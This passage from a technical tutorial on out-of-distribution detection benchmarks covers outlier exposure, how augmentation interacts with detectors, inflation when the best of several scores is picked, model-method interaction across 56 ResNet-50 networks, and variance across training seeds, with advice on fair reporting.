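Outlier exposure changes the training loss. Let p be the softmax probabilities, K the number of classes, y the correct class of a familiar picture x, and x′ an outlier. In the form used by Li and colleagues, the loss is

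L = average over ID pictures of [−ln p_y(x)] + α · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(x′)]

The first term is the usual classification loss, and the second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The weight α was 0.5 in their experiment.

Suppose otters are among the outliers. The classifier from earlier gives the otter probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so its outlier loss is 2.40. The minimum for three classes is ln 3, or 1.10. The gradient for each logit is its probability minus 1/3, which is 0.60 for cat, −0.29 for horse and −0.32 for ship, so training lowers the cat logit and raises the other two. If training makes the three probabilities equal, the otter's maximum softmax score rises from 0.06 to 0.67, above the threshold of 0.2.

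Like the ordinary training loss, the outlier exposure loss does not constrain the overall level of the logits. Three logits of 0 and three logits of 10 both minimize it, but their energies are −1.1 and −11.1, and an energy detector would score the second as strongly in-distribution. Outlier exposure therefore trains the softmax score directly, but whether it also helps detectors based on energy or the maximum logit has to be measured.

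Adding outliers to training increases the compute needed for each step. Li and colleagues used 256 outliers for every 128 familiar pictures, which triples the number of images per step. A version trained without outliers on the same familiar pictures for the same number of epochs therefore uses less compute.

#### Results on different data sets

The table compares outlier exposure with maximum softmax probability on a normally trained network. The AUROC figures are from Zhang and colleagues and are averaged over three training runs.

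| ID data | Test group | Normal training, softmax | Outlier exposure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.03 | 94.82 | +6.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.73 | 96.00 | +5.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.27 | 88.30 | +8.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 77.76 | 81.41 | +3.65 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 83.34 | 84.84 | +1.50 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 90.13 | 89.02 | −1.11 |

The gains were large on the CIFAR sets. On ImageNet-200, where the outliers were the other 800 ImageNet classes, the gain was small on near-OOD data, and performance fell on far-OOD data. Classification accuracy fell by about half a point on each data set, for example from 95.06% to 94.63% on CIFAR-10.

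Zhang and colleagues don't say which score the outlier-exposure results use. Wang and colleagues list softmax as the original method's score, and if the benchmark also used it, these are matched comparisons. Tests by Wang and colleagues show that the choice among the simple scores would hardly matter on CIFAR-10. They scored the same kinds of network in several ways and averaged AUROC over six OOD sets, one of which was the resized scene photographs with visible artefacts.

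| Score | Normal training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 93.41 | 98.57 |
| Maximum logit | 94.38 | 98.58 |
| Energy | 94.53 | 98.57 |
| Energy with ReAct | 93.46 | 84.51 |
| GODIN | 97.21 | 89.84 |

After outlier exposure, the three simple scores are almost equal, but energy with ReAct falls by 9 points and GODIN by 7. Adding ReAct to energy lowers performance by 1 point with normal training and by 14 with outlier exposure. On these data, the effects of outlier exposure and ReAct therefore each depend on whether the other is used.

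#### Outlier exposure at scale

With ImageNet as the ID data, outlier exposure can help or hurt depending on the score used. When Wang and colleagues used scene photographs as outliers for a ResNet-50, AUROC on the hard set of new classes fell from 75.01% to 73.45% with softmax but rose from 75.05% to 75.58% with the maximum logit. A paper could truthfully report either result, but comparing softmax without outlier exposure to the maximum logit with it would show a gain of 0.57 points that mixes two changes.

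Wang and colleagues tested an easy and a hard set of new classes for each of ImageNet, birds, cars and aircraft, and scored everything with the maximum logit. Using scene photographs as outliers lowered AUROC on six of the eight tests, all except the two for ImageNet. Using the general photo collection YFCC15M lowered it on all eight. On the easy set of new aircraft, AUROC fell from 90.65% to 74.20%.

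Wang and colleagues blame the outliers rather than the loss. For individual OOD test pictures, they looked up the closest training pictures among both the familiar images and the outliers. In the small benchmarks the closest ones were outliers, so the network had learned to make uncertain predictions on similar pictures. In the large benchmarks the closest ones were often not outliers. Their measure of the distance between an outlier set and a test set applies the same idea by averaging the distance from each test picture's scaled features to its k nearest outliers. On CIFAR-10, replacing the 300,000 random images with the much larger YFCC15M did not improve results.

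Another possible reason is that a general photo collection probably contains many pictures of the ImageNet classes, and outlier exposure would train the network to make low-confidence predictions on those too. One could test this by removing such pictures from the outlier set and training again.

### When augmentation helps one detector more than another

AugMix is a data augmentation method that blends each training picture with altered copies of itself. It was not designed for OOD detection, but Zhang and colleagues found that it improved several detectors on ImageNet, some far more than others.

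| Detector | Standard training | AugMix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.02 | 77.49 | +1.47 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 79.94 | +2.56 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 82.16 | +3.99 |

If the gains from ASH and AugMix simply added up, ASH on the AugMix network would have reached a near-OOD AUROC of 79.64%, which is the softmax baseline plus 2.15 points for ASH and 1.47 for AugMix. It reached 82.16%, so 2.52 points came from the combination. On the full-spectrum test, AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC by 2.35 points for softmax and by 8.45 for SHE, which compares features with a stored template for each class.

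ASH gains 2.15 points over softmax when both use the standard network, and 4.67 points when both use the AugMix network. Comparing softmax on the standard network with ASH on the AugMix network would overstate ASH's gain as 6.14 points, because the networks also differ.

The size of this interaction is uncertain, though, because the ImageNet networks may differ in more than augmentation. Zhang and colleagues used official weights for training methods where they could, and otherwise fine-tuned a standard network for 30 epochs. They trained the ImageNet-200 networks themselves, which should make those networks more closely matched. On ImageNet-200, AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC by only 0.15 points for softmax and 0.49 for ASH. The direction is the same, but the effect is so much smaller that we can't tell from the ImageNet figures alone how much AugMix itself contributed.

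Augmentation can also help one detector and hurt another. RegMixup, which trains on ordinary images and blends of two images, raised softmax on ImageNet-200 from 83.34% to 84.13% but lowered ASH from 82.38% to 79.38%. In CIFAR-10 tests by Wang and colleagues, energy beat softmax by 94.5% to 93.4% with normal training but lost by 83.5% to 87.8% with the related method Mixup. Mixup raised classification accuracy slightly, from 95.45% to 95.81%, so anyone choosing the training recipe by accuracy would have picked the network that was worse for both detectors.

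### Comparing families at equal information

If one family gets an added component and another doesn't, the difference in their results reflects the component as much as the family. In the CIFAR-10 near-OOD results of Zhang and colleagues, outlier exposure reached 94.82% and the nearest-neighbours detector 90.64%, but only the outlier exposure network had been trained with outliers. The gap therefore doesn't show that classifier-based detection is better than feature-based detection. On the normally trained network, nearest neighbours beat softmax by 2.6 points.

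A grid of family by information avoids this confusion. Each column gives every family the same data.

| Family | ID data only | Plus OOD validation data for settings | Plus outlier images for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-based | Maximum softmax, energy | ODIN | Softmax or energy on a network trained with outliers |
| Feature-based | Plain or relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours with tuned k | Mahalanobis or nearest neighbours on the same outlier-trained network, or with outlier features as a second reference set |
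| Uncertainty-based | Ensemble with mutual information | Monte Carlo dropout with tuned rate | Ensemble of outlier-trained networks |
| Hybrid | ViM with a fixed number of directions | ReAct with tuned cap | ReAct on the outlier-trained network |

Differences within a column come from the method, and differences along a row show how much the extra information helps that family. Benchmarks often leave the feature-based cell in the last column empty, even though features may also benefit from outliers. Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure made activations in later layers, which most feature-based detectors use, better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

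A feature-based detector can also use outliers without retraining the network. One simple way is to compute a mean for the outlier features, measure the distance d_out to it, and subtract that from the distance to the nearest class:

S(x) = minᵢ dᵢ(x) − d_out(x)

Suppose the outliers in the otter example have a mean of (9, 5) and the same spread as the classes. The otter, at (8, 4), is 10 from the cat mean and 1.25 from the outlier mean, so it scores 8.75. A typical cat, at (6, 1), scores −18.25, so the detector correctly separates the two. A foggy picture that barely activates either feature, at (0, 0), is also 10 from the cat mean, and plain Mahalanobis distance would flag it just as it flags the otter. But it is 45.25 from the outlier mean, so it scores −35.25 and looks more familiar than the typical cat. With the outliers added, the detector still flags inputs that lie in their direction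 but misses inputs that lie in another.

Li and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They chose the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from a particular OOD set and computed Mahalanobis distance on those alone, which raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But with a small vision transformer, the directions that worked best for one set of new classes worsened detection on textures and plants. Feature-based detectors in the last column therefore need to be tested on a source unlike the outliers, just as outlier exposure does.

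### Reporting both versions

When a paper tests two versions of a method, picking the better one separately for each test set is unfair. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure was better on near-OOD data (84.84%) and plain softmax was better on far-OOD data (90.13%). Averaging these two figures gives 87.5%, but the actual detectors average 86.9% and 86.7%. No one could deploy this combination as a detector, and the same is true of ODIN with separate settings for each OOD set.

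As with checkpoints, reporting the better of two versions inflates the result even when they are equally good. If each figure has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the larger of two is on average 0.56 points too high, and the largest of four about 1.03 points too high. Versions tested on the same pictures share some of their error, which makes the excess smaller, but a method with several versions still has an unearned advantage over a method with one. Domain generalisation researchers call any choice that uses the test data "oracle selection" and ask authors to disclose it. Lee and Kang apply the term to OOD detection.

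Whether to include the component is a setting like any other, so the same tuning rules apply. The table should still report both versions, because the chosen one shows what the tuned method achieves and the difference between them shows what the component contributes. Reporting only the better version would also hide any test sets where the component hurts performance.

A comparison should report accuracy alongside AUROC because the detector is meant to protect a classifier. The results are from Zhang and colleagues on ImageNet-200. UDG is a training method that extracts outliers from a mixed pool of unlabelled images.

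| Version | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy | Outliers in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, standard training | 83.34 | 90.13 | 86.37 | No |
| Softmax, RegMixup | 84.13 | 90.81 | 87.25 | No |
| Outlier exposure | 84.84 | 89.02 | 85.82 | Yes |
| UDG | 74.30 | 82.09 | 68.11 | Yes |

Outlier exposure gives the largest gain in near-OOD detection. RegMixup achieves about half of that gain without using outliers, and it also improves far-OOD detection and classification accuracy, so many users would prefer it. UDG lowers accuracy by more than 18 points, which would rule it out for most purposes even if it detected OOD inputs well.

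A comparison table needs at least two columns for compute, one for training and one for use. For training, the number of networks and the number of images each one processes are easy to report. For use, measured time is more reliable than the number of passes. Zhang and colleagues timed each detector with a ResNet-50 on batches of 200 ImageNet images, from when the network received a batch to when the scores came out, and averaged five runs. Softmax, the maximum logit and ReAct added little time to an ordinary forward pass. ASH also uses a single pass, but it and nearest neighbours were among the detectors that could take orders of magnitude longer. Memory is also worth reporting when a method stores training features, because the version with the component may not fit on the device that has to run it.

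## What goes wrong when several scores are reported from one trained model?

A researcher can get many detection scores from one trained network with little extra computation. Maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and energy all come from the same forward pass. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) computed those three and two versions of Mahalanobis distance, and all five together added only 19% to 25% to the computation of the pass. Papers therefore often list ten or twenty scores for one network. Such a list is useful, but it isn't enough to show which family of detectors is better.

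### What a shared network is good for

Using one network for every score removes all differences in training between the detectors. Networks trained with the same recipe differ from run to run, and a good run tends to raise many detectors' AUROCs together. Let s be the standard deviation of each detector's AUROC across training runs, and let r be the correlation between two detectors' AUROCs across those runs. The difference between their AUROCs has a standard deviation of s√2 if each detector has its own network, and s√(2(1 − r)) if they share one. With s = 1 point and r = 0.8, sharing a network reduces this standard deviation from 1.41 points to 0.63.

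Sharing one trained model also allows the scores to be compared image by image. When softmax accepted the otter image and Mahalanobis distance flagged it, the disagreement could only be due to the scoring formulas, because both scores came from the same network.

Reporting several scores from one trained model suits someone who already has a classifier and wants to know which score works best with it. It is weaker evidence about which family of detectors is better, because a different network might reverse the ranking. It also leaves out deep ensembles, so the comparison often includes no uncertainty-based detector.

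### Scores that are nearly the same score

With only two classes, maximum softmax probability and the entropy of the softmax probabilities rank pictures identically. If the larger probability is p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1. A prediction of 90% has an entropy of 0.33 and a prediction of 60% has an entropy of 0.67, so the second ranks as more OOD under both scores. Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't change the order either, because the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. If a table for a two-class problem listed softmax, softmax with temperature and entropy in separate rows, all three would have the same AUROC on every test set.

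Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Such scores also have the same false positive rate at any true positive rate.

With three or more classes, maximum softmax probability and entropy can rank inputs differently. Probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% have the same maximum as 60%, 20% and 20%, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

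Energy and the maximum logit are not equivalent, but they are close. The sum inside the energy formula includes the largest term, exp(max f), and has K terms in all, none larger than that one. At a temperature of 1, therefore,

maxᵢ fᵢ ≤ ln Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ fᵢ + ln K

The middle quantity is the energy with its sign reversed. It exceeds the maximum logit by at most ln K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. If the top logits of two pictures differ by more than ln K, the two scores rank them the same way. The gap between the scores equals −ln p, where p is the top softmax probability, so it is usually much smaller than ln K. It is 0.07 for the otter and 0.69 for a picture with a top probability of 50%. The two scores can therefore differ noticeably only on pictures the network is unsure about.

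Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested 17 existing scores on two ImageNet networks, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, with five types of unusual input: new classes, images altered to mislead a classifier, computer-generated images, corrupted images and images showing several ImageNet classes. The table gives the average AUROC for each type on the vision transformer.

| Score | New classes | Misleading | Generated | Corrupted | Several classes |
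|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 95.25 | 59.73 | 66.08 | 83.60 | 71.63 |
| Energy | 95.52 | 59.72 | 65.91 | 83.83 | 71.27 |
| ASH | 95.52 | 59.72 | 65.91 | 83.83 | 71.27 |

Energy and ASH have identical results in all five columns, so ASH's removal of activations apparently had no effect on this network. The maximum logit is within 0.4 points of them in every column. If all three had beaten a rival, the three wins would be little more evidence than one. On the ResNet-50, however, ASH reached 69.61% on the misleading images and energy reached 59.59%. How closely two scores agree therefore depends on the network as well as the formulas.

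A family with more detectors also has more chances to rank first in any single test, even if the families are equally good. Krumpl and colleagues, for example, tested seven classification-based detectors but only four feature-based ones.

#### Scores that differ more than they seem to

Similar-looking scores can also rank pictures differently. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out which score an ideal network would produce under several methods that train on outliers. Fine-tuning for energy leads to a score equivalent to q, the probability that a picture is ID rather than an outlier. Outlier exposure leads to

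q · (m − 1/K) + 1/K

where m is the probability of the most likely class, assuming the picture is ID. Take K = 10 and two pictures. The first has q = 0.9 and m = 0.5, so it is probably familiar but hard to classify. The second has q = 0.6 and m = 0.9. The energy method ranks the first as more familiar, 0.9 against 0.6. Outlier exposure ranks the second as more familiar, 0.58 against 0.46. In their experiments, however, these methods performed similarly when everything else about the training was the same.

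#### How to count overlapping evidence

Treating overlapping scores as independent can make a picture look more unusual than the evidence supports. For each score, a picture's p-value is the share of ID pictures that look at least as OOD as it does. Fisher's method combines p-values by adding up −2 ln p, and it assumes the scores are independent. Suppose a picture has a p-value of 5% on one score, and someone lists the same score again under another name. Fisher's method then gives a combined p-value of 1.7%, about a third of the original, although the second listing adds no information.

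*Combine and Conquer* (2024) makes this point about real scores, since an input that is high on one useful score is likely to be high on others. It applies Brown's correction, which accounts for this correlation and would restore the 5% in the example. The correction makes the threshold meaningful but doesn't change the order of the pictures, so AUROC stays the same.

Scores from one network are not always redundant. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) plots three scores for ImageNet-200 images and textures, and the three together separate the two groups better than any one does alone. The scores were chosen because they were uncorrelated, so the plot shows that complementary scores exist but not how common they are.

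Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured how the scores varied together on held-out ImageNet pictures and avoided combining several highly correlated ones. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the remaining scores, which can flag an unusual combination of values even if each value is ordinary by itself. On the vision transformer, the best combination had an average AUROC of 84.42%, against 77.56% for the best single score. On the ResNet-50, the gain was smaller, from 71.93% to 73.87%. Each network needed a different selection of scores because the correlations differed.

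### Choosing the best score afterwards

A researcher who computes ten scores from one trained model and reports only the best one will overstate that score's performance, even if all ten are equally good. The overstatement is smaller than it would be with independent errors, because scores from one network share much of their error.

To see how much smaller, write the measured AUROC of score j as

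Aⱼ = A + s · (√r · u + √(1 − r) · vⱼ)

Here A is the true AUROC, which is the same for every score, and s is the standard deviation of each measurement. The number u is the luck that all the scores share, and vⱼ is the luck of score j alone. Both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and r is the correlation between any two measurements. Choosing the largest Aⱼ can't change u, so the selection works only on vⱼ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of ten independent values of vⱼ is 1.54 on average. The expected excess is therefore

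1.54 · s · √(1 − r)

Suppose ten scores all have a true AUROC of 85%, with s = 1 point and r = 0.8. The highest measured AUROC will average 85.7%, because the expected excess is 1.54 × 1 × √0.2 = 0.69 points. If a paper compares the score that measured highest with a single baseline score whose true AUROC is also 85%, the expected gain is 0.69 points, all of it from selection. The table gives the expected excess in points for other cases with s = 1.

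| Scores computed | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 21 | 1.89 | 1.34 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Ten near-copies of the energy score would have a correlation close to 1, so picking the best of them would inflate the result only a little. Ten scores from different families would be less correlated, and the inflation would be larger. The formula also assumes that the scores are equally good. If one is better than the rest by several times s, it will nearly always win, and its measured AUROC will be close to its true one. The inflation is therefore worst when the scores perform similarly, which is also when a reader most needs to know which is better.

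In real comparisons, the method that scores best can depend on which runs are averaged. Kirchheim and colleagues ran each of their methods on 1,000 random choices of known and unknown classes, then repeatedly drew five of those runs and recorded which method had the best average. On Tiny ImageNet, measured by average precision with OOD as the positive class, every method, including plain softmax, came out best in more than 15% of the draws.

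Choosing the score on an OOD validation set removes only part of the inflation. The error in an AUROC comes partly from the limited number of test images and partly from the training run. Using separate images for validation removes the first source, but the validation and test results still come from the same network. If this network happens to suit the energy score, that score will probably win on both sets, while another score might win on a network retrained from the same recipe. A claim about the recipe or the method therefore needs confirmation on a newly trained network, though this doesn't matter to someone who will deploy this exact network.

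### When the network suits one score

A result from one network may not carry over to another, partly because training runs differ by chance. A larger reason is that training recipes change features and logits systematically, which can help one detector and hurt another.

Krumpl and colleagues measured how much the choice of trained model matters, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet. One network followed the original training recipe. Another 22 used various kinds of data augmentation, 15 used adversarial training (on images altered to mislead the network), and 10 used elaborate modern recipes designed for accuracy. Seven learned their features with contrastive or self-supervised methods, and one had random convolutional filters.

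They ran 21 detectors on every network, with eight OOD test sets in four groups. The near group was SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far group was iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O. The extreme group contained handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, and the synthetic group contained artificial images that probe weaknesses such as sensor failures. Default settings usually come from tuning on the original recipe, so they retuned each detector's settings on held-out validation data.

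#### Splitting up the variation

They then used an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a set of results into shares for each factor and for each combination of factors. Take two invented networks and two detectors:

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90 | 85 |
| Network B | 80 | 85 |

Each detector averages 85, so the choice of detector explains none of the variation on its own. Network A averages 87.5 and network B averages 82.5, and this difference explains half of the variation. The other half comes from the model–method interaction, because X does better than Y on network A and worse on network B. Someone who tested only network A would conclude that X is the better detector.

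The next table gives the shares that Krumpl and colleagues found for AUROC.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD group | 34.22% |
| Model–method interaction | 21.05% |
| Model | 9.69% |
| Method | 7.08% |
| Method and OOD group together | 5.30% |
| Model and OOD group together | 3.39% |
| All three together | 8.66% |
| Remainder | 10.62% |

The OOD group accounts for the most variation in results, since some test sets are harder than others. The model–method interaction comes second and accounts for about three times as much variation as the method alone. The result therefore depends more on how well the detector suits the network than on which detector is used.

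With 56 networks and 21 detectors, the interaction between network and detector has 55 × 20 = 1,100 degrees of freedom, so it would include some random variation even if the detectors' relative performance were the same on every network. The published test statistics imply that this variation would account for about 2.5 of the 21 points, so most of the effect remains.

The size of the interaction also depends on the test sets. Leaving out the near-OOD group raised the interaction's share of the variation to about a third. Nearly all the detectors do poorly on near-OOD data, so their scores differ less there. Leaving out one of the other groups gave shares between 16.5% and 22.5%.

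Each recipe has only one trained network, so the analysis can't separate the effect of a recipe from the luck of one training run. The shares also depend on which recipes are in the collection. More than a quarter of the networks used adversarial training, and leaving them out would change the shares somewhat.

#### Specialists and generalists

No detector was best everywhere. Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE, which rescales a network's late activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, but it was only 5.15. GRAM, which compares statistics of activations from many layers with those of the training data, averaged 6.54 and had a narrower confidence interval. Several classification-based detectors, including maximum softmax probability, ranked near the bottom.

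ASH, SCALE, ReAct, DICE (which drops the less important weights of the last layer) and GradNorm (which uses gradients) had their best or nearly their best results on the ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe. Researchers probably developed these detectors on similar networks. Because the original ResNet-50 is a standard test network, comparing detectors on it alone favours those designed around it. By contrast, average AUROC was only 1.74 points lower on the other networks than on the original for GRAM, and 2.17 points lower for fDBD, which uses distances to the classifier's decision boundaries.

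ReAct is an example of a detector that can lose its advantage. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better) with plant photographs from iNaturalist as the OOD data. MixUp trains on blends of two images, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and TorchVision 2 uses both along with several other techniques.

| Recipe | ID accuracy | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
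| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

ReAct makes about half as many errors as the maximum logit on the original network, but more on the TorchVision 2 network. ReAct's cap works when OOD images produce more erratic activations than ID images do. The newer training recipes compress the features. Under TorchVision 2, the feature vectors became much shorter and less spread out, the share of activations near zero rose more than a hundredfold, and the pattern that ReAct relies on mostly disappeared.

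In the table, accuracy also rises as detection gets worse. Across all 56 networks, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the original recipe (a rank correlation of 0.38), then fell slightly at higher accuracies (−0.08). Choosing a network by accuracy is therefore risky on ImageNet, as it was with Mixup on CIFAR-10.

Some scores also depend heavily on whether the classifier is right. Krumpl and colleagues measured AUROC separately for ID images that the network classified correctly and for those it misclassified. The averages were 90.72% and 67.70% for maximum softmax probability, 89.13% and 83.96% for nearest neighbours, and 89.67% and 89.66% for GRAM. A network that makes many mistakes therefore puts softmax at a disadvantage against GRAM, even on the same images.

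#### Other architectures

Changing the architecture can also reverse a ranking. In the tests by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance on the last layer was the best of the 17 single scores on the vision transformer, with an average AUROC of 77.56%, but third from last on the ResNet-50, with 62.16%. A paper that tested only one of these networks could have called feature-based detection the best approach or one of the worst, depending on which network it used.

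*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found the same problem with detectors that use a vision-language model, which is trained on captioned images and can classify pictures from class names alone. Replacing only that model changed which detector did best.

#### Text classifiers

The same problem occurs with text. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, objected that earlier work on text mostly ranked detectors on a single model. They fine-tuned three pretrained language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on four classification data sets, with three seeds each, and tested detectors at several checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. The table gives the average AUROC for two of the models. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews that the classifier labels positive or negative.

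| ID data | Model | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 80.2 | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 85.8 | 84.9 | 82.3 |
| IMDB | BERT | 89.2 | 85.6 | 96.5 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 91.2 | 88.6 |
| All four data sets | BERT | 89.6 | 89.7 | 95.9 |
| All four data sets | RoBERTa | 91.4 | 91.7 | 91.7 |

Over all four data sets, Mahalanobis distance leads by about 6 points with BERT and ties with energy with RoBERTa. On SST-2 alone, it beats softmax by 9.9 points with BERT and loses by 3.5 with RoBERTa. Two studies of SST-2, one using only BERT and the other only RoBERTa, would have reached clear but opposite conclusions about feature-based detection.

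The results also depended on the choice of checkpoint. On SST-2, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance varied by up to 10 points during training. Longer training made detection worse for every combination of model and detector except Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, although validation loss showed no sign of overfitting.

Colombo and colleagues also proposed their own detector, TRUSTED, which averages a text's activations over all layers and measures how central the result is among the training texts of the predicted class. It had the best overall average, 97.0% compared with 93.8% for Mahalanobis distance. But on RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance overtook it after 10,000 steps, so testing only the final RoBERTa checkpoint would have put Mahalanobis distance ahead.

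### Accuracy from one version, detection from another

Researchers who have several trained networks may report the best classification accuracy and the best AUROC without saying that they come from different networks. Among the 56 networks of Krumpl and colleagues, the TorchVision 2 network had the highest accuracy, 80.92%, and the AugMix network had an average AUROC of 89.72% over all detectors and test sets. Quoting those two figures together would wrongly suggest that one network achieved both, when the TorchVision 2 network's average AUROC was 74.33% and the AugMix network's accuracy was 77.63%.

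The same problem occurs with text models. On SST-2, RoBERTa classified more accurately than BERT (95.2% against 92.7%), but Mahalanobis distance worked better as a detector on BERT. A table that lists accuracy and detection separately can easily combine RoBERTa's accuracy with BERT's detection result, as if both came from one model.

Results from different systems can also be mixed within a single method. An ensemble's averaged prediction is often more accurate than any one member's, but Mahalanobis distance needs the features of a particular network. If a paper reports the accuracy of the whole ensemble next to the AUROC of one member, a user has to run every member to get that accuracy, although the compute reported for the detector may cover only one. Each row of a results table should describe one system, with accuracy, AUROC and compute all measured on the same weights.

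### Reporting several scores fairly

The simplest way to avoid picking a winner afterwards is to name a primary score before looking at any test results. A comparison of families needs one primary score per family, one metric and one group of test sets. For example, a paper might state, "The primary comparison is energy against relative Mahalanobis distance, by average near-OOD AUROC. All other results are exploratory." Selection then doesn't inflate the primary scores, whatever the other results are. If an exploratory score does better, the paper can report this as a hypothesis to test on new networks.

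The declaration should also cover the networks. Trying several training recipes and reporting the one on which a new detector does best is the same kind of selection as picking the best of several scores.

Authors should also report every score they computed, including those that performed poorly. Readers can then see how many scores the best one was chosen from and estimate the likely inflation from the formula. A table of correlations between the scores on ID validation images would help readers identify near-duplicate rows, and it requires no OOD data. Where two scores are mathematically equivalent, one row is enough. Guille-Escuret and colleagues left out one version of a detector called DOCTOR because it would have had the same AUROC as maximum softmax probability.

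The remaining problem is that the chosen network may suit one score better than the others, so the comparison needs more networks. A reasonable minimum for ImageNet would be the original ResNet-50 recipe, a recipe that mixes images, such as CutMix, a modern high-accuracy recipe, and a vision transformer. The paper should report results for each network as well as the average, because the average alone would hide a reversal like ReAct's. If a detector wins on only some networks, the paper should name them.

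Testing several networks takes little compute when the scores need no retraining, because trained weights for many recipes are public. Krumpl and colleagues ran all their experiments on one workstation with two graphics cards. Anyone who can't do this can still use their advice: detectors that rank highly on established benchmarks usually remain reliable on standard networks, while those based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, are safer on heavily regularised ones.

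Testing an ensemble of five this way under four recipes takes 20 trained networks, compared with four for a single-network score. But each member can also serve as a single network, so the same 20 networks provide five separate training runs per recipe for every classifier-based and feature-based score.

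## How many training runs are needed, and when does a difference count?

Comparing detectors across several recipes does not show how much each result would change if someone trained the same network again. Five independently trained networks per recipe are a reasonable minimum for a claim about a detector. Three are enough only when the gap between two detectors is large compared with the variation between runs. More training runs reduce only the variation that comes from the training seed. A repeated comparison could also differ in its choice of known classes, its test images, its OOD data sets, or the training data that a feature-based detector stores.

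### Where the variation comes from

The training seed fixes the random starting weights, the order of the training images and the random alterations to them. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks for each benchmark except full ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD data, the standard deviation of AUROC across the three networks was 0.25 points for maximum softmax, 0.20 for nearest neighbours and 2.40 for Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.09 for Mahalanobis distance, so a detector that is stable on one data set may not be stable on another.

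Networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in OOD detection. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet with different seeds, and their accuracies ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%. They then tested RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of a network's features before computing the logits. With plant photographs as OOD data, its FPR95 (with ID as positive) was 46.58% on one network and 84.70% on another. The energy score had an FPR95 of 60.92% on the first network and 53.31% on the second, so RankFeat did better on the first and the energy score did better on the second.

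Some of the spread in accuracy between runs comes from the choice of test images rather than the networks. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. The best run was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the worst. But when Jordan split the test set in two, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that accuracy on unlimited new images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points across runs.

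That reassuring result did not hold for unfamiliar inputs. Among 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary pictures and 0.257 on sketches of the same classes. Jordan did not measure AUROC, but OOD detection also depends on how a network responds to inputs unlike its training data, so large differences in AUROC between seeds are probably real.

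By a standard approximation, the finite test set gives an AUROC of 90% with 9,000 ID pictures a standard error of about 0.9 points with 500 OOD pictures and 0.24 points with 9,000. Two detectors that score the same pictures share much of this error. To estimate the error that remains in their difference, one can draw test pictures at random with replacement, keep both scores for each picture together, and recompute the difference in AUROC many times. This gives an interval for one trained network but doesn't measure how the difference varies between training runs.

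The choice of OOD data sets can matter more than either. Averaged over the five DenseNets, energy beat softmax by 2.06 AUROC points on plants, 4.14 and 5.50 on two collections of scenes, and 6.16 on textures. Training with more seeds would not remove this roughly threefold variation between data sets.

Some detectors add their own randomness. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) presents a detector that trains a small extra network. Across five seeds for that network, the detector's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 94.02% to 94.17%, while the standard deviation across the three underlying classifiers was 0.39 to 0.59 points. Repeating only the detector's training would have greatly understated the uncertainty in the result.

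### Choosing the known classes

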